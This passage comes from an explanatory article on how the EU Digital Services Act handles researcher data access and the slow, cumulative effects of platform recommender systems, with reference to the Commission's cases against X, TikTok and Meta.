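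The Irish regulator has the power to request restricted data for researchers. It published guidance in February 2026 but had not yet used this power when Matheson, a law firm, discussed the process later that year. For public data, X rejects about three quarters of applications and TikTok approves about three quarters, according to conference notes on the blog snurb. AlgorithmWatch, a campaign group that has tried both routes, found that its attempts at research turned into full-time disputes about compliance, according to Marsh.

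Companies do face penalties for blocking access. The Commission fined X €120 million in December 2025, and Stravato Emes attributes €40 million of that to failures to give researchers data. Tech Policy Press' *What the X Fine Reveals About Data Access Under Article 40* reports that the Commission treated charging for access as an unlawful restriction when researchers have no dedicated alternative, and said that platforms can't refuse someone public data solely because they don't belong to an institution. This will help people who collect public posts, but posts alone don't show who saw them.

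### Do these duties reach slow effects?

As written, the DSA can cover effects that build up over time, because it requires companies to consider how the design of their recommenders contributes to systemic risks. In its case against TikTok, the Commission treats repeated exposure as a possible source of harm even when each video is allowed. If the Commission confirms its finding, companies with similar feeds will find it harder to argue that checking videos one at a time is enough.

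The duties have not yet produced the evidence needed to measure such effects. An annual report can describe a risk in the same terms every year without tracking any users over time. Regulators can still compare successive reports. In a separate case about scam advertisements on Facebook and Instagram, the European Commission noted that the risk had remained largely unchanged over Meta's first four annual assessments (*Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act*, 2026). Such comparisons would be much more useful for recommenders if the reports included consistent measures of exposure.

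Enforcement is also slow compared with how quickly platforms change their software. Stravato Emes estimates that proceedings take one to three years, by which time the platform may have replaced the system under investigation. A fine can still punish past conduct, but a remedy designed for the old system may not work on the new one.

The DSA covers the loop through other people's clicks least well. The Commission's public account of the TikTok case is about a person's own interactions, and checks on individual feeds can miss changes that affect everyone. The DSA doesn't prevent the Commission from treating such changes as a systemic risk, but it doesn't explicitly require companies to run the experiments with separate training data that could detect them.

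Other countries have adopted rules that overlap with parts of the DSA. China's rules on algorithmic recommendation, in force since March 2022, require companies to let people turn off personalised recommendations. Britain's Online Safety Act 2023 requires services to consider their algorithms when assessing the risk that users will encounter illegal content. Neither provision specifically requires a company to measure how its recommender changes a user's exposure over months.

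The Commission could ask for more suitable evidence in the TikTok case without waiting for a new law. TikTok could take a random sample of users who had watched a video about a topic such as extreme dieting, and report how many similar videos each of them got each week afterward, along with the dates of any model changes. It could also randomly assign users to two strengths of its dispersion model, both at least as protective as the current one. A yearly count of removed videos would not show whether the stronger version reduced repeated exposure in the first week but not in the eighth.
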